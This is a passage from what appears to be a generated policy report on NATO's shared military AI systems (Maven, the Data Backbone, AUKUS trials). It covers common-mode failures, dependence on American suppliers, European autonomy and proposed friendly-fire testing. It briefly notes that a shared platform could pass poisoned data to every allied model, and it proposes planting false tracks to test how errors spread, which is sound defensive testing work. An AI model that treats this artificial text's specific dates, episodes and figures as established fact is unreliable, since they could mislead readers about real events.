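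Common-mode failure is a separate danger because it can happen without complex interactions. One bug in a program that all allies use to combine radar reports could mislead them all at once, much as the matching Patriot batteries misled each other in 2003. Maven's support for different AI models reduces the chance that every member relies on the same faulty model, but this does not help if the shared platform that feeds those models is faulty or passes poisoned data to all of them.

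### Dependence on American companies and decisions

A government can also cut off access to a shared supplier. In June 2026 a US export-control directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026).

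Any allied defence staff using those models would have lost access along with everyone else. No public account appears to show that this happened or disrupted an operation. The models NATO names as examples for Maven come from Mistral and Meta, not Anthropic. If NATO runs downloaded copies on its own servers, they would keep working after a supplier cut off access, although updates might stop. The episode shows that a decision in Washington can remove a model from allies overnight, but not that NATO's system failed.

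Suddenly losing the system could cause accidents if crews had come to rely on it. An air-defence unit that normally sees every ally on its screen may have little practice at telling friends from enemies by radio. The Data Backbone is better protected against sudden loss because its code is open, so allies with engineers who understood it could keep it running without American help. NATO owns the data in Maven but would still need software to replace Palantir's.

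American policy may also make alternatives harder to build. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter, reported by Reuters in August, to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft said that membership of Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, was incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The apparent target was a Chinese-led organisation, but the wording could also cover independent efforts by allies. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

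### The European case for independence

ICDS argues that Europe's NATO members must be able to use military AI without the United States, especially the advanced models that would coordinate operations. It is concerned about changing standards as well as lost access. European governments had assumed that the AI-enabled weapons they bought from America would follow principles both sides had agreed on. American policy now puts more weight on speed and less on regulation, so a European army could find that its supplier has changed the standards behind a system it already uses.

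Some governments are looking for alternatives. The Dutch House of Representatives called for a European replacement for Palantir's products within two years, and France tested its own AI-powered command system, Arcadia, during a NATO exercise in 2026. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French army staff, asked whether France should "adopt Maven blindly" or look for other solutions, according to AFCEA. David blamed European criticism of Palantir on a misinformation campaign. That may account for some of the criticism, but it does not address the concern about depending on a foreign supplier.

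Vandier argues that Europeans who want a replacement must show they can deliver a working system quickly, and that decades of underinvestment in cloud computing and chips have left them reliant on others. He thinks Europe's realistic short-term aim is greater control over its data, its intellectual property and its decisions about sharing (The European Conservative's *Europe Has No Rival to Palantir’s War AI, NATO Says*). Agence Europe reported that he has also called for systems that keep working when communications degrade. An independent European platform would need this ability as much as an American one.

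Spending levels support Vandier's caution. Five American companies expected to spend more than $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure, while the European Union's plan for large AI computing centres aims for about €30 billion in public and private money. Even a European model would probably run on American chips. Brookings therefore recommends that middle powers keep enough of their own capacity to switch suppliers, without trying to replace every American product. For a military platform, this would mean storing data in a form that another company's software can read and practising the switch before a crisis.

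European systems would not automatically work together, either, and independence from America could leave Europe with many national systems instead of one foreign one. CEPA, a Washington think tank, says allies are hiring national companies to build separate defence clouds. It wants them to reinforce common systems for sharing and security. NATO itself is behind some of its members in adopting cloud technology, a Romanian commander said in July (Hill (2026), in *Nato struggle to keep up with allies’ cloud adoption*).

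The GLOBSEC US Foundation, a policy institute, warns of "unmanaged decoupling" between NATO, which puts interoperability first, and the EU, which gives more weight to technological sovereignty and its own industry. A country that belongs to both could receive EU money for a military system that does not work with NATO's network. The institute thinks decisions in the next two or three years will determine whether this happens, and proposes that both organisations adopt a common approach to building responsibility into systems from the design stage.

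Politics limits how closely NATO and the EU can coordinate. The dispute between Turkey, which belongs only to NATO, and Cyprus, which belongs only to the EU, has long held back cooperation. The EU's security research institute reports that joint meetings of ambassadors resumed in 2025 after a three-year gap but remain largely formal (EUISS, 2026). Staff do most of the work, across 74 practical areas. They could agree on message formats, but rules on when AI may use force would need political approval.

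### A platform or common standards

Allies would keep more of the protection that comes from diversity by using different systems with common standards than by sharing one system. Each country could run its own classifier and send the others its label, the confidence score, the sensor it used and the time of the observation. In the helicopter example, the receiving software could use the observation time to project the late radar report's position forward before comparing it with the new one. A receiver could also tell whether two matching labels came from separate sensors or from two copies of one report.

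Standards have common-mode failures too. If the rule for recording time is ambiguous, every system that follows it may make the same mistake. Standards also work only if countries follow them, and CSIS notes that NATO has no way to enforce standards for AI. A platform enforces its rules automatically, because a system that sends data in the wrong format won't connect.

| | Maven | Data Backbone | AUKUS trials |
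|---|---|---|---|
| What it joins | Command systems at NATO headquarters | Allies' sensors and forces, starting in the east | AI models and uncrewed vehicles |
| Secrecy of the data | Can handle classified data | Unclassified only | Not specified in public accounts |
| Main supplier | Palantir | US Army, with open code | All three partners |
| Status in late 2026 | In use | Tested in controlled settings | Experimental |

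NATO can use different approaches for different tasks. The Atlantic Council argues that shared cloud infrastructure for intelligence would suit an alliance whose members want to keep their own data, and Chatham House's *For NATO's collective defence, Europe must lead on data sharing* (2025) calls for Europeans to lead the effort. A shared platform seems a good choice for headquarters, where people have time to question its output. For weapons that react in seconds, separate classifiers linked by strict standards seem safer, as long as allies have agreed what happens when the classifiers give conflicting results. Neither Maven nor the Data Backbone settles what happens then or whose rules apply to a strike.

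### Tests that could show fewer accidents

NATO's AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide system of testing and greater interoperability between members' AI. NATO testers could run the same simulated battle with separate national systems, with a shared platform, and with different systems that follow common standards. They would measure how often each arrangement attacks a friendly vehicle and how long it takes. They would also count how often it misses an enemy, because counting only friendly fire would favour a system that never shoots.

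The trials would have to be large. If separate systems attack 2 per cent of friendly vehicles, testers would need about 2,300 friendly vehicles under each arrangement for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 1 per cent. They would need more if the same crews took part repeatedly, because one crew's mistakes tend to be similar. Simulators make trials of this size affordable, and a smaller field trial could check whether real radars and tired people behave as simulated.

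Engineers would test for the kind of accident Perrow described by putting a false hostile track or a delayed message into one country's feed. They would count how many allies accepted the error and measure how long the first correction took. An integrated system might have fewer errors on an ordinary day and still spread the planted error much further. Engineers would also cut the connection to the platform, or withdraw one supplier's model halfway through the test, to see whether crews can carry on safely without them.

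The AUKUS partners could run a simpler comparison with equipment they already have. Each country's vehicle would process the same scenes using its own model, then an ally's, then both. The scenes would include allied vehicles and kinds of terrain that were absent from both models' training data. Testers would repeat the comparison after every retraining to catch any update that made a model worse at recognising friendly forces.

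Shared systems could eventually supply the figures missing from the Red Sea and Kuwait cases. If they recorded every encounter with a friendly aircraft and every wrong label, investigators could compare the error rate between allies with the rate inside one country's forces. Operators would have to log mistakes that people caught in time as well as shootdowns, because caught mistakes are far more common and would let investigators detect a difference years earlier.
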